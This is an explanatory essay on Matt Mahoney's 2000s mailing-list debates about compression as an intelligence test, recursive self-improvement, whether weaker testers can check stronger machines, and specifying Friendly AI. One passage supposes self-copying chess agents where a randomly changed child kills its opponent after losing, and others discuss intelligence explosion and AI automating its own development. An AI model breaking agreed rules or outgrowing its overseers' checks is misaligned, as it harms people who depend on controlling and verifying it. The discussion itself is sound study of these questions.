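# Matt Mahoney on the SL4 and AGI mailing lists in the 2000s

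## What were the two lists, and why did Mahoney say there that compression measures intelligence?

Matt Mahoney is a computer scientist who writes data compression programs. In the second half of the 2000s, he argued often and at length on two email lists, SL4 and AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do the range of intellectual work a person can. People on both lists debated how to build such a machine and whether humanity would survive it.

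Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, ran SL4. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale that ranks ideas about future technology by how startling they are. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to 6 February 2000. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described a moderated "topic focus" list that preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". Wei Dai, Rolf Nelson and Justin Corwin, among others, posted there. In 2009 Yudkowsky opened the forum LessWrong, which drew some of its first users from SL4, according to LessWrong's history. By March 2011 a subscriber was proposing to close the list because it had so little traffic.

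Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, ran the AGI list, and the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute sponsored it. Mark Waser, David Clark and James Ratcliff regularly argued against Mahoney there. The two lists overlapped, and Hibbard posted the same reply to Yudkowsky on both (*Two draft papers*, 2006).

Mahoney was arguing with Ratcliff on the AGI list before April 2007. That month, Waser answered Mahoney's case for compression with "We've had this argument before". Mahoney was posting on SL4 by October 2009, in *to-do list for strong, nice AI*.

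In *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) traces his interest in the subject to 1999, when he first proposed that text prediction is all a machine needs to pass the Turing test. In 2000 he wrote a neural network text compressor fast enough for practical use and began PAQ, a series of open-source compressors that won the Calgary challenge, a standing competition, in 2004. He told a newsgroup in 2005 that some of his doctoral work had been on language models, until he "switched to a less interesting topic where I could get funding". In 2006 he set up the Large Text Compression Benchmark, a public ranking of programs by how small they can make a sample of Wikipedia. The Hutter Prize, which pays for progress on the same task, grew out of it that summer.

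### Prediction and code length

Lossless compression encodes data in fewer bits while letting a decompressor restore the original exactly. It works because some strings are more likely than others, and a program that can identify the likely ones can give them shorter codes. If a model assigns probability p(x) to a string x, the ideal code for x is log2(1/p(x)) bits long, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for a probability of 1/1,024.

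Mahoney explains in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* how a program gets within a bit of that ideal by using arithmetic coding, which turns a whole text into a single binary fraction. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first characters in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the text's actual first character, divides that slice among the possible second characters, and continues to the end of the text. Each step multiplies the width of the slice by the probability of the next character given everything before it, so the final width is p(x), and specifying a point in that slice takes about log2(1/p(x)) binary digits. The decompressor runs the same model, makes the same divisions and recovers the text from the number.

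So the coding is easy, and all the difficulty lies in the model. If text follows a distribution L and the compressor assumes M, the average compressed length is −Σ L(x) log2 M(x) bits, which is lowest when M equals L, so errors in the model add bits. A program that assigns "roses are rod" the same probability as "roses are red" wastes space on every such pair. File size therefore measures the model's knowledge of English without a human grader.

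The more general notion behind this is algorithmic complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. K(x) can be tiny even when x looks like noise. Mahoney's example is a billion zero bytes encrypted with the key "foobar". The description fits on one line, but anyone without the key would have to guess it or break the cipher to compress the result. No program can compute K in general. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits. That program would itself be shorter than 10,000 bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. A contest can therefore only record an upper bound on K, the length of the shortest description found so far. The rules have to count the decompressor as well as the compressed file, because otherwise an entrant could store the whole text in the decompressor and submit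 an empty file.

### From the Turing test to a benchmark

In Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Mahoney argued that a perfect text compressor would already contain what a machine needs to win this game. A machine that can compute P(s), the probability of any string s in human dialogue, can also compute the probability of each possible answer a to the conversation so far, q, as P(qa)/P(q). If it draws its replies according to these probabilities, they have the same distribution as a person's, so the judge has no way to tell the two apart.

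The reverse does not hold, so Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, called ideal compression the harder problem. A machine can fool the judge with a wrong model. Suppose people asked the colour of roses answer "red" 70% of the time and "white" 30%, and the judge knows this. Human answers then average 0.88 bits of surprise for the judge. A machine that always says "red" averages 0.51, so a judge who goes by probability alone will take it for the human. A compressor that always predicted "red" would fail badly, because it would have no reasonably short code for "white".

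The argument is mathematically sound, but it covers only ideal compression of dialogue and leaves open how close to ideal a real program must come. An average over a billion characters can also hide errors that matter. Predicting the wrong digit at the end of a sum adds only a few bits to the total, but a judge would quickly notice the mistake. Mahoney often wrote that compression and AI were "equivalent", but he had shown an implication in only one direction, as he said himself when pressed in 2006.

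Jim Bowery, who had been campaigning for a compression prize, suggested Wikipedia as the file to compress, and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter put up the money. *Introducing the Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge* (Bowery, 2006) announced a prize fund of 50,000 euros. Baldrson reported on the news site Slashdot, in *Compress Wikipedia and Win AI Prize*, that the program to beat on the first 100 MB sample was paq8f, one of the PAQ line. The official rationale relied on AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable model of an ideal agent, which a critic, David Kinny, called irrelevant to machines with limited resources. Bowery had quoted Mahoney's text in that thread, in *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence* (2006), and Mahoney replied that the prize served only "the lesser goal of language modeling". In 2020 Hutter raised the prize fund to 500,000 euros and moved to a 1 GB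 file, as Baldrson reported in *'Hutter Prize' for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge Increased to 500,000€*.

The target came from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1950 he had people guess a text letter by letter and estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. Mahoney simulated the guessing game with known models and settled on about 1 bit per character. Capitals and punctuation, which Shannon left out, add roughly a quarter of a bit. In June 2005 Mahoney said the best programs reached 1.2 to 1.3 bits per character. He admitted that nobody had measured how well people predict this Wikipedia file, with its markup and tables.

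### The proposal of April 2007

On 18 April 2007 Mahoney brought all this to the AGI list. He first described an AGI as the operating system of a personal computer, with no files or programs for the user to manage. The user could tell it to write and submit a research paper, or to find consulting work and make money. The user could also show a camera five sides of a scrambled Rubik's cube and ask what the sixth looked like. Mahoney then proposed two tests for such a system.

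For text, the program must compress 1 GB to about 1 bit per character, or 125 MB, including the decompressor, with no prior training. Mahoney chose 1 GB because it is roughly the amount of language a person encounters between infancy and adulthood. He didn't allow more because a large enough collection lets a program look things up instead of learning them. He wanted to exclude, for example, a Google model built by counting five-word sequences in 10 TB of text.

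For video, the program must compress 20 years of DVD-quality film, watched 16 hours a day, from 275 TB to 800 MB. The compression may be lossy. An audience watches a two-hour film and, a day later, watches either the same film or a version that has been compressed and decompressed. The program passes if viewers cannot tell which one they saw with better than 75% accuracy.

The arithmetic behind the input figure is correct. Sixteen hours a day for 20 years is enough time for about 58,000 two-hour films, which come to 275 TB at 4.7 GB each. The output figure does not match his stated rate of 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day, which gives 4.2 billion bits, or about 525 MB. Reaching his 800 MB would take 10 bits a second around the clock, or about 15 bits a second during waking hours.

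The rate is a bigger problem than the slip. Mahoney called it a rough guess, and only one of his three pieces of evidence, the information in transcribed and compressed speech, gave a figure near 10 bits a second. Landauer's 1986 estimate of human long-term memory, a billion bits over a lifetime, works out at half a bit a second. Mahoney got 0.3 bits a second from Standing's experiment, whose subjects saw 10,000 pictures in five days and later remembered about 80% of them. That average includes the nights; during the viewing itself, his assumption of 16 bits a picture gives nearly 3 bits a second. If Landauer was right, everything a person remembers over a lifetime fits in 125 MB, and 800 MB for the films alone is far too high.

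D.P. Kingma objected that what a film leaves in memory is personal, more like an impressionist painting than a photograph. Mahoney answered that the test would average over a large audience. That makes the test fair but also harder to pass, because a film that satisfies a mixed audience has to keep details that any one viewer would have forgotten.

### The objections

Waser objected that the same knowledge can be put into words in a "near infinitude" of ways, while a lossless test requires the machine to reproduce the author's exact wording. He thought this was far harder than AI without the requirement, and had no benefit. Ben Rudiak-Gould had argued similarly, in reply to Bowery's announcement, that a lossless record of every physics experiment would contain a few kilobytes of theory and terabytes of randomness, so intelligence would hardly help compress it.

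Mahoney told Rudiak-Gould that Wikipedia has little noise and that noise handicaps every entrant equally. He made the second argument to Waser too, but Waser replied that fairness was irrelevant. Mahoney then calculated that if a sentence has 1,000 equivalent wordings, recording which one was used takes log2 1,000, or about 10 bits. Waser accepted the calculation but held that the encoder and decoder would need vastly more knowledge to handle every possible sentence. Mahoney asked him for a model that separated deep knowledge from wording, and then for a 100-character sentence with 2^50 equivalent wordings. At 1 bit per character, such a sentence takes 100 bits, so the wording would have to account for 50 bits to make up half the total.

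It is a good challenge, and a rough count shows why Waser would have struggled with it. A hundred characters is about 18 words. To reach 2^50, each word would need seven interchangeable alternatives, more than English usually offers. With three alternatives per word, the choice takes 28 or 29 bits, well over Mahoney's 10 but short of 50. Mahoney therefore had the better argument about the share of bits. But Waser was asking how much a program must learn to save those bits. Predicting which of three synonyms a given author will pick may take a great deal of machinery and save a bit or less each time. An entrant in the contest can gain this way without knowing anything more about the world.

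Clark denied that compression had much to do with understanding. He pointed out that a book shrinks to almost nothing if you refer to it by its title, but there is no intelligence in the title. (The rule about counting the decompressor deals with this case, since the decompressor would have to contain the book.) Mahoney asked what understanding meant in a computer. Clark answered with a metaphor in which pairs of numbers are plotted on a graph, and understanding is the slope and intercept of the line through them. "Now you are talking about compression," Mahoney replied. He was right, because once you have the line, you need to store only the X values and a rule for computing Y.

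Clark also asked whether understanding would still make people intelligent if they had unlimited storage and no need to compress anything, but he got no direct answer. He had objected to the Turing test because a machine would have to learn to lie and to get sums wrong, and Mahoney agreed that these were good reasons to use a different test. That concession also weakened the case for Mahoney's own test, because a compressor of human text has to predict human errors too, and its output is longer when it fails to.

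Andrew Babian doubted that recognising and reproducing are the same task, since people who know a picture well still cannot draw it. Mahoney answered that a lossy compressor first applies a function f that discards what people do not perceive, as the JPEG image format does with fine colour detail, and then compresses the rest losslessly. Decompression has to run f backwards, which he expected to be easy for a machine, though he could not prove it. He also said that people cannot compress text, despite predicting it so well, because a decompressor must repeat the compressor's probabilities exactly and neurons are too noisy to give the same number twice.

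Another objection in the 2006 newsgroup debate was that no program could understand words without ever having seen or touched anything. Mahoney thought text was enough for any test conducted in text. A compressor that has processed "lock" near "boat" and "canal" in some passages, and near "key" and "door" in others, can tell the two senses apart. He also asked what question about swimming a non-swimmer who had read about it could not answer.

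In his reply, Ben Goertzel did not object to "awesome compression abilities" as a test for advanced AGI, but he doubted that improving existing compressors step by step would achieve them. He wrote that this was like trying to reach the moon by improving pogo sticks, and that a different sort of architecture would be necessary.

### What large language models have shown

The hosts of the podcast CoRecursive gave the mark to beat on the text test's 1 GB file as 110 MB. That is 0.88 bits per byte, below Mahoney's threshold, even though the prize counts the decompressor and limits entrants to roughly one processor core. Yet the winning program could not work as a consultant. The threshold was a poor stand-in for matching people at prediction. Easily compressed markup may lower the figure, and since human performance on the file is unknown, a person might do much better than 1 bit per byte.

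The idea behind the number has done far better. Large language models first learn by predicting the next fragment of text, and the error that this training reduces is the code length described above. They can write a research paper or a working program on request, which is much of what Mahoney wanted from his operating system. Developers also train them on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, so prediction doesn't explain all of their ability. Still, learning to predict, mostly from text, has brought machines much closer to general ability. This supports Mahoney against Clark, who had thought a statistical model of English "far removed" from AGI. It also weakens Waser's objection, because the models learned despite the extra burden of predicting exact wording, with all its arbitrary choices.

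They did not do it under Mahoney's rules, which count a model's size against it. The 2026 essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* works out that a model that is 1 TB larger and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of input makes up for its extra size only after about 800 TB of text. It can never do so on a 1 GB file, and by the letter of the contest a model like GPT-5 is "stupider than a cat". Clark's unanswered question looks better now, because developers gave their models abundant storage and the models became more capable.

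Goertzel was right about the contest. According to the same essay, the Hutter Prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years, and its winning entries resemble feats of low-level optimisation more than the research that led to language models. On the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which has looser rules and allows a graphics processor, the programmer Fabrice Bellard reached first place with nncp, which uses a small version of the Transformer, the neural network design behind those models. The leap came from a new architecture, as Goertzel had said it must, but that architecture was for predicting text, so the compressor writers had been pursuing a good goal.

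The 1 GB limit has held up worst. In the *Rationale*, Mahoney argued that a larger sample would lead to inferior language models, because a program could count how often a sentence occurs instead of learning the rules that make it acceptable. But two months before the April thread, in a discussion that Bowery opened under the title *Google Founder*, Mahoney tended to agree with Larry Page that sheer computation would solve AI. He estimated that a program finds exact matches for sequences of about three words with 1 GB of text, and about five with 10 TB. He added, "This is not AI, but it gets you closer." He expected the extra text to give longer matches, but in large neural networks it produced models that handle sentences nobody has written before. Their success doesn't show how to learn a language from no more text than a child hears, which is the problem the limit was meant to pose, because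 they were trained on so much more.

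## Did Mahoney think AGI was feasible, and could it improve itself?

Mahoney expected people to build AGI, but he doubted a shortcut that SL4 subscribers often discussed, in which somebody writes a modest "seed" program that rewrites itself into something far more intelligent than its author. This is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), where a system makes itself or its successor more intelligent, and the successor does the same in turn.

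In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked SL4 on 15 June whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement (RSI), however small. He had in mind a simulated environment whose agents become more intelligent without anyone outside judging their fitness or telling them how to improve. The ban on outside judgment excluded genetic algorithms, where programs change at random and survive by passing a test that someone else chose. If no such model existed, he asked, why believe that humans were on the threshold of RSI?

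He listed arguments on both sides. In favour, he noted that computers might match the brain's computing power within a few decades, and that making a machine more intelligent should then be a simple hardware upgrade. He also estimated that about 10^7 bits of genetic information produce a brain able to learn 10^9 bits. The design of the brain is therefore a hundred times smaller than what one person can learn, and he concluded that people are capable of understanding it. (That is a little quick, since having room for a blueprint doesn't mean you can read it.)

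Mahoney argued against recursive self-improvement (RSI). He pointed out that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200, and said he knew of no model of RSI apart from evolution. He also argued more generally that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own, and that an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart".

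### Complexity is not skill

The first argument is almost a theorem, but Peter de Blanc found the gap in it within days. Suppose a machine builds a copy of itself with the stored model number raised by one, and each copy does the same. The descendants are all different, so there are infinitely many of them, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original. Some descendant must therefore be the first to exceed the original's complexity, which means its parent built a machine more complex than itself.

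McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, agreed and gave the correct version, which is that the output is at most as complex as the program and its input together, plus a small constant. He added that this hardly matters for AGI. A billion PCs can do vastly more work than one PC, but they have roughly the same algorithmic complexity, because a short instruction turns the description of one into the description of a billion. Any real device also takes in a lot of complex input.

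Yudkowsky answered the same kind of argument in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He accepted that a closed system without a source of true randomness cannot gain complexity, but argued that complexity does not measure intelligence. If a short program simulates evolution through 10^44 organisms and prints out the winner, the winner is no more complex than the program, however able it is. Taking in random bits would make a person more complex without teaching them anything.

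More computing time can make a program much more capable while barely changing its complexity. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* gave the example of two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. One has played a single game and the other 10^20. Their source code differs by a few characters, so their complexity is nearly the same, but only the second can already play Go well.

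Mahoney had raised this possibility himself on the AGI list, asking in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement* whether a simpler program could make up for lesser knowledge with brute-force computation. He cited a 2006 paper by Shane Legg, who had proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. This proof is the best support for linking complexity with ability. But a useful machine, unlike Legg's predictor, doesn't have to cope with every possible sequence, including ones built to defeat it.

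Part of Mahoney's argument still holds. As the same LessWrong commenter pointed out, a sealed program cannot learn how a coin landed outside by rewriting itself. By Mahoney's own measure of intelligence this is a serious limit, because a program that has never seen English cannot learn to predict Wikipedia by studying its own code. But a program that has already read Wikipedia may have drawn only a few of the conclusions that follow from the text, and a faster or better-organised successor could draw more.

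The second argument, that the maker of a smarter agent must already be that smart, depends on what "already" means. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, set out a version of it as a proof by contradiction. If a program that cannot solve a problem can rewrite itself into one that can, then the rewriting was a step in solving the problem, so the original program could solve it. The proof holds only if a program counts as able to do whatever it or its descendants will ever do. Yudkowsky mocked this as the view that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist".

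### Chess to the death

In the thread, Stuart Armstrong offered what he called a "crude simplistic model" of RSI. He thought he had shown that simple agents could improve themselves without evolution, and that there were approximate ways to measure intelligence above the human level. He could not show that the two could be combined to produce self-improvement at or above the human level.

Mahoney replied on 20 June that an agent which starts out artificially crippled and then loses its handicap is not an example of RSI, unless it can tell for itself that its offspring has lost the handicap. Even then, he said, it can only get back to the level of the uncrippled original. He also objected to the proposed tests, such as winning an election or making a hit film. He argued that these depend on the judgment of voters or filmgoers, who are collectively more intelligent than any one person, and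 that nobody could use such a test to detect more intelligence than all of humanity has.

He then tried to build a model himself, using tasks that are hard to do but easy to check, such as factoring large numbers, proving theorems and winning at chess. An agent makes a randomly modified copy of itself, the two play chess, and the loser dies. After many rounds the survivor should play very well. But a child changed at random might not respect the agreement, and might kill its opponent after losing its queen. If the designer rules out cheating, the agents eventually work out perfect play and have nothing left to improve. (Checkers had reached that point in 2007, when researchers solved it.)

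Replacing chess with factoring ever larger numbers would remove the ceiling, but Mahoney saw a deeper problem, which was that "there are no provably hard problems." We call a problem hard because many people have tried and failed to solve it, so an agent that solves it has proved itself only slightly more intelligent than they were. He concluded that choosing a set of hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

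In a last variant, parent and child invent puzzles for each other that are easy to check but may or may not be hard to solve. Mahoney believed this would fail because a random change usually makes the child less intelligent, and the puzzles would be too poor a test to make up for that. He was guessing, without numbers to support it. Evolution has the same difficulty and overcomes it by testing a great many children.

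### Can a weaker tester check a stronger machine?

The dispute resumed in October 2009, when a subscriber called Luke posted a to-do list for building AI that included automated intelligence tests. Mahoney told him that you can't test for intelligence unless you are smarter than the test taker, because otherwise you don't know whether its answers are right.

Luke's counterexample was RSA, an encryption system whose public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. He would give the machine a public key and an encrypted message, and ask for the private key. Finding the key may take enormous computing power, but creating the test and checking the answer take very little. Mahoney asked what Luke would do if the machine said it would need 10^100 years because no faster method existed. Luke would have no way to know whether this was true.

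Each of them was right about one of the possible answers. A weak tester can confirm a solution but usually cannot confirm that none was within reach. Confirming a solution is often enough for self-improvement. If a child breaks a key that its parent could not, the parent can check the solution, which establishes that the child is better at breaking keys.

Some problems are provably hard. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, for chess generalised to boards of any size, the time needed to find perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. But Mahoney was right in 2009 that nobody had proved any problem to be both hard to solve and easy to check, in the usual sense that checking takes polynomial time and solving does not. Such a proof would settle the P versus NP question, which is still open.

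He added, wrongly, that even if P and NP differ, we would not know which NP-complete problems are hard. Those problems all convert efficiently into one another, so if one is hard, they all are. We would still not know which *instances* are hard, as he had put it more carefully in 2008. His example was subset-sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a set add up to zero. It is NP-complete, but the answer is obviously no for the numbers 1 to n, and obviously yes once you add −1 to the set. Proving that a problem is hard in general therefore doesn't give an examiner hard questions to ask.

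It still doesn't follow that setting hard questions takes as much intelligence as answering them. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, multiplying two large random primes produces a hard question with very little computation. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so Mahoney's claim has been neither proved nor refuted.

Mahoney's own list of tasks in 2008 had included proving theorems, because a machine can check a proof mechanically. In 2005, Georges Gonthier had completed a version of the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions share one, and the program Coq checked every step. Coq could never have found the proof itself. So in mathematics, at least, a tester need not be smarter than the test taker.

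### The draft paper

On 14 September 2008 Mahoney announced to SL4 that he had written a "(rather trivial)" recursively self-improving (RSI) program, along with a draft paper defining the term. Yampolskiy gives the fullest account of the definition. A goal is a function that scores every output. A program has that goal if, after some point, its score never falls and keeps rising without limit as the program gets more running time. For a program Q to improve on P, both must have the goal, and Q must score higher at some running time. P1 is an RSI program if the input −1 makes it output P2, the same input makes P2 output P3, and so on forever, with each program improving on the last.

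This requires very little. Take de Blanc's machine, a program that contains a number n, prints n × t when given t, and responds to −1 by printing a copy of itself with n increased by one. If the score is the size of the number printed, every generation outscores its parent, without end, but nobody would call any of them intelligent.

Mahoney's main result was that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n. You can recreate generation n from just P1 and the number n by running P1, then running each program's output in turn until you reach the nth. Writing down n takes about log2 n bits, so a million generations add about 20 bits and a billion add about 30. Yampolskiy took this to mean that RSI, though possible in theory, would yield very little knowledge in practice. The result is a sound bound on information, but the AlphaZero objection applies if it is read as a bound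 on ability.

Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, objected to the definition on different grounds, arguing that a computer makes no basic distinction between program and data. On this view, a program that "rewrites itself" is just using its memory, and the rewriting is an illusion. Mahoney conceded the point two days after announcing the draft, acknowledging that RSI under his definitions was no different from any simple program that would score higher if it ran longer.

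Mahoney asked how to define recursive self-improvement (RSI) better. He suggested that books on how to write books might count, as might computer-aided software engineering and genetically engineering people for larger brains, but that machine learning, human education, evolution and economic growth would not. He wanted RSI to mean improvement using no outside information that was unavailable at the start, by agents that know the goal and can test their own progress towards it. Education doesn't qualify because a teacher and a student have different goals.

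In October Denis suggested treating self-improvement as finding solutions that use less time and memory. He thought doing this for all problems was hopeless, but that a program could make progress by restricting itself to the problems that actually occur, which he believed were far fewer than the mathematically possible ones. This approach was more promising because its definition of improvement included running time, which Mahoney's complexity bound had ignored.

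Years later, summing up two decades of research for the AGI list, Mahoney wrongly cited the same draft as having shown that RSI in a closed environment is *impossible*. The draft defined RSI, gave a program that met the definition, and set a limit on how much information such programs could gain.

Others have since answered his request for a model, with mixed results. Wang's *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) defined one class of RSI systems and showed that computable, efficient examples exist in a restricted case. In simulations, the running time grew logarithmically with the number of possibilities to search. Alexander's *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) studied populations of idealised AGIs that create further AGIs, and concluded that for one theoretical type of intelligence, a parent cannot create a more intelligent child without outside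 help. This is closer to Mahoney's view, though it too depends on how one measures intelligence.

### The internet and a quadrillion dollars

Mahoney told Luke that "we will find another way to build AI" and that the internet was getting smarter. He had proposed a design for this in 2008, in which AGI would emerge from many specialised programs written by different people and competing with one another.

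Mahoney explained the network to a discussion group in July 2011. To the user, it would look like an email program without a "to" box. You write a message, and the network delivers it to the people and machines for which it is likely to be relevant. Each computer stores information about some topic and about other computers with similar knowledge, so they can forward a question until it reaches an expert. Owners compete for reputation by supplying useful information, because the owner of a trusted computer can charge for ranking messages higher. Someone would have to write the protocol, which would be a small job, and the public would supply the knowledge and hardware.

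Abram Demski asked what Mahoney's proposal offered that the existing internet didn't, and how it would stop large companies from dominating. Mahoney answered that a distributed index would remove their advantage in content and speed, though they would keep their better reputations. He admitted that judging relevance and reliability was a hard problem for a computer, and wrote that the market would determine the winners. This left the hardest part of building an AGI to the competitors in that market. So far, the most capable systems have been general models built by a few large companies.

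He was counting on the size of the prize, which he valued at $1 quadrillion (10^15 dollars). He got this figure by dividing the value of the world's labour by the interest rate, the standard formula for the price of a permanent income. As an illustration, if the world's workers earn $50 trillion a year and the interest rate is 5%, machines that did all that work for ever, at no running cost, would be worth $50 trillion / 0.05, or $1 quadrillion. At 10% they would be worth half as much, and at 2.5% twice as much.

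The sum explains why people would keep trying, but it overstates what any builder could earn, because competition would push the price of machine labour down towards the cost of running the machines. In his later summary on the AGI list, Mahoney gave $1 quadrillion as the probable *cost* of automating all labour. He was thinking of several billion machines of human ability rather than one. If there were five billion, again as an illustration, each would cost $200,000. But what people would pay for the machines only limits what they can cost if they are to be worth building, and can't be used to estimate the actual cost.

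### Explosion or slow climb

Yudkowsky expected something much faster. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued on 1 December 2008 that a process good at improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway, once it is turned on itself. Progress accelerates if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, and dies out otherwise. He thought steady progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely.

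The economist Robin Hanson was debating the subject with Yudkowsky at the time. Hanson opened with the example of companies whose tools help improve other tools, sometimes in a loop. Such loops run through the whole economy without causing explosive growth, so we have to measure how strong the feedback is to know whether a loop will cause it. Yampolskiy notes that Yudkowsky later considered the possibility that returns would be only logarithmic.

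In the same later summary, Mahoney reported that the accuracy of text prediction rises with the logarithm of computing time and memory, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. He based this on tests of thousands of versions of about 200 compressors, using up to 32 GB of memory and a million operations per byte. If that trend holds for intelligence in general, a machine that only adds hardware will not undergo an intelligence explosion. The trend is weaker evidence about a machine that invents a better method, because a new method can improve accuracy at every level of resources.

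Goertzel thought that the first human-level AGIs would not rewrite themselves into superintelligences because "they won't be smart enough to do that!" People have human-level intelligence and cannot redesign their own brains. Readers on LessWrong replied that a machine's source code should be much easier to understand than a brain, and that an AGI with a toddler's general ability might be far better than a toddler at programming. Their reply has held up well, since AI became very good at writing code before it matched people at everything else. But Goertzel had also said that it is hard to draw a rigorous line between learning and self-modification, and Denis's exchange with Mahoney had ended on the same point two years earlier.

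Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* proposes that developers add one new mechanism at a time to a system and then compare the new version with its parent on a wide range of tests. This may well work, but it breaks Mahoney's first rule because the tests come from outside the system.

### AI research in 2026

AI now does a growing part of the work of building AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes RSI as already emerging inside the leading companies, whose systems automate more and more of their own development. Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from the AI company OpenAI of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, programs that write and test software on their own. It rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. Spending measures use rather than results, but researchers probably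 wouldn't have quadrupled it in two months if the agents didn't help.

In November, Willison (2026) quoted a passage from Anthropic about "compute multipliers", discoveries that get more out of the same hardware. Anthropic expects its model Claude to find them entirely by itself as recursive self-improvement (RSI) approaches. This forecast implies that people were still involved in finding them in November.

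Whether any of this counts as RSI depends on the definition. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noted in July 2026 that some people use the term for any feedback from AI's abilities into AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development without humans. Its researchers stopped using RSI as a technical term and instead set out to estimate how strong the feedback is. They found that shortages of data, computing power or experiments might halt an acceleration, but the evidence for any of these was not overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

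The companies' models don't meet the conditions for self-improvement that Mahoney set in June 2008, because they learn from outside data and people choose the goals and many of the tests. But that September he listed computer-aided software engineering as a possible case of self-improvement, and this includes a researcher using a coding agent to build the next one.

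## Why did Mahoney doubt that Friendly AI could be specified or tested?

Yudkowsky wanted to build Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity and stay so as it changes itself. In 2004 he proposed a goal for it called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. For example, if someone reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, they want a drink. Under CEV, the AI would act on that wish and ignore the mistaken one for the bleach. Programmers would write a procedure for working out what people would want instead of listing good outcomes in advance, and the AI would act where those wishes agree.

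### 10^17 bits

Luke's to-do list of October 2009 treated building Friendly AI as ordinary software engineering. Developers would write down the requirements, write automated tests for friendliness and for intelligence, and then build and revise prototypes until one passed all the tests. Mahoney replied that the first three steps were wrong and that the rest depended on them. He rejected the intelligence tests because he thought a tester must be smarter than what it tests. His other two objections were about Friendliness.

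Mahoney estimated that a definition of Friendliness has an algorithmic complexity of 10^17 bits. He defined Friendliness roughly as doing what people want and settling conflicts as an ideal market without secrets would. To work out the result, you need to know what 10^10 people want and how much they want it, which depends on what they know. Each person has roughly 10^7 bits of knowledge that nobody else has, so the total is 10^10 × 10^7 = 10^17 bits.

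That is 12.5 petabytes, or 12,500 one-terabyte disks. At 1 bit per character, each person's share is ten million characters, which would take about 185 hours to dictate at 150 words a minute. A month later, in *The Jaguar Supercomputer*, Mahoney (2009) estimated a brain's memory at 10^9 bits, so he was assuming that about 1% of what a person knows is unique to them. His post to Luke gave no source for the figure.

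Even if Mahoney's number is right, most of the bits describe details. Anything that every person wants, such as not to be killed, has to fit in a single brain, so by his own figures these common wishes take at most 10^9 bits, a hundred-millionth of his total. An AI might need the bits that differ between people to decide which of two families should have a house by a lake, but it doesn't need most of them to decide whether to leave humanity alive. Mahoney conceded something similar about brains when he told Luke that building *a* brain, good enough to pass the Turing test, might take less information than copying a particular one.

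The short definition has its own gap. Mahoney asked whether everyone would have equal rights or whether money would count, as in a real market. Suppose a millionaire would pay $10,000 for a plot by the lake, and a poor family would give everything it has, $1,000, to live there. A market would give the plot to the millionaire, though most people would say the family wants it more. "What people want" and "what a market would decide" can conflict, and the definition leaves open which should take priority.

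### Is it cheating to point at people?

Luke said that writing a definition of that size was impossible and asked for one of around 10^5 bits, about 12 kilobytes. He insisted that he was serious when he wrote that if the list could not hope to produce Friendly AI, its members should admit this quickly, so that everyone could decide how to spend the time they had left, whether on prayer, enlightenment or heroin.

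He then made a better argument, that programmers often need only the bits that represent an object's interface, not the bits that represent the object itself. A program can look up a customer's address with one command to a database, without containing the addresses or the details of how the database stores them.

Mahoney had already admitted that his own definition was "cheating", because it pointed to human brains instead of describing their contents. It would be cheating in a compression contest, where the decompressor has no outside source of information. But an AI working in the world can ask people questions and watch what they do.

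Mahoney was in effect estimating how much an AI might have to learn, while Luke was asking how much programmers would have to write. The first quantity is K(y), the complexity of y, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs y starting from nothing. The second is K(y|x), the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. If y is everything people want and x is the people themselves, K(y) could be 10^17 bits while K(y|x) is tiny.

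In his essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky suggested that a program describing the entire universe, with every civilisation in it, might take only about 500 bits, roughly the length of the laws of physics. But the program would also produce every other possible history. Programmers who used it to define Friendliness would still have to specify which history contains the people they mean, and that could take an enormous number of bits. An AI on Earth can skip this step because the people it needs to consult are already there.

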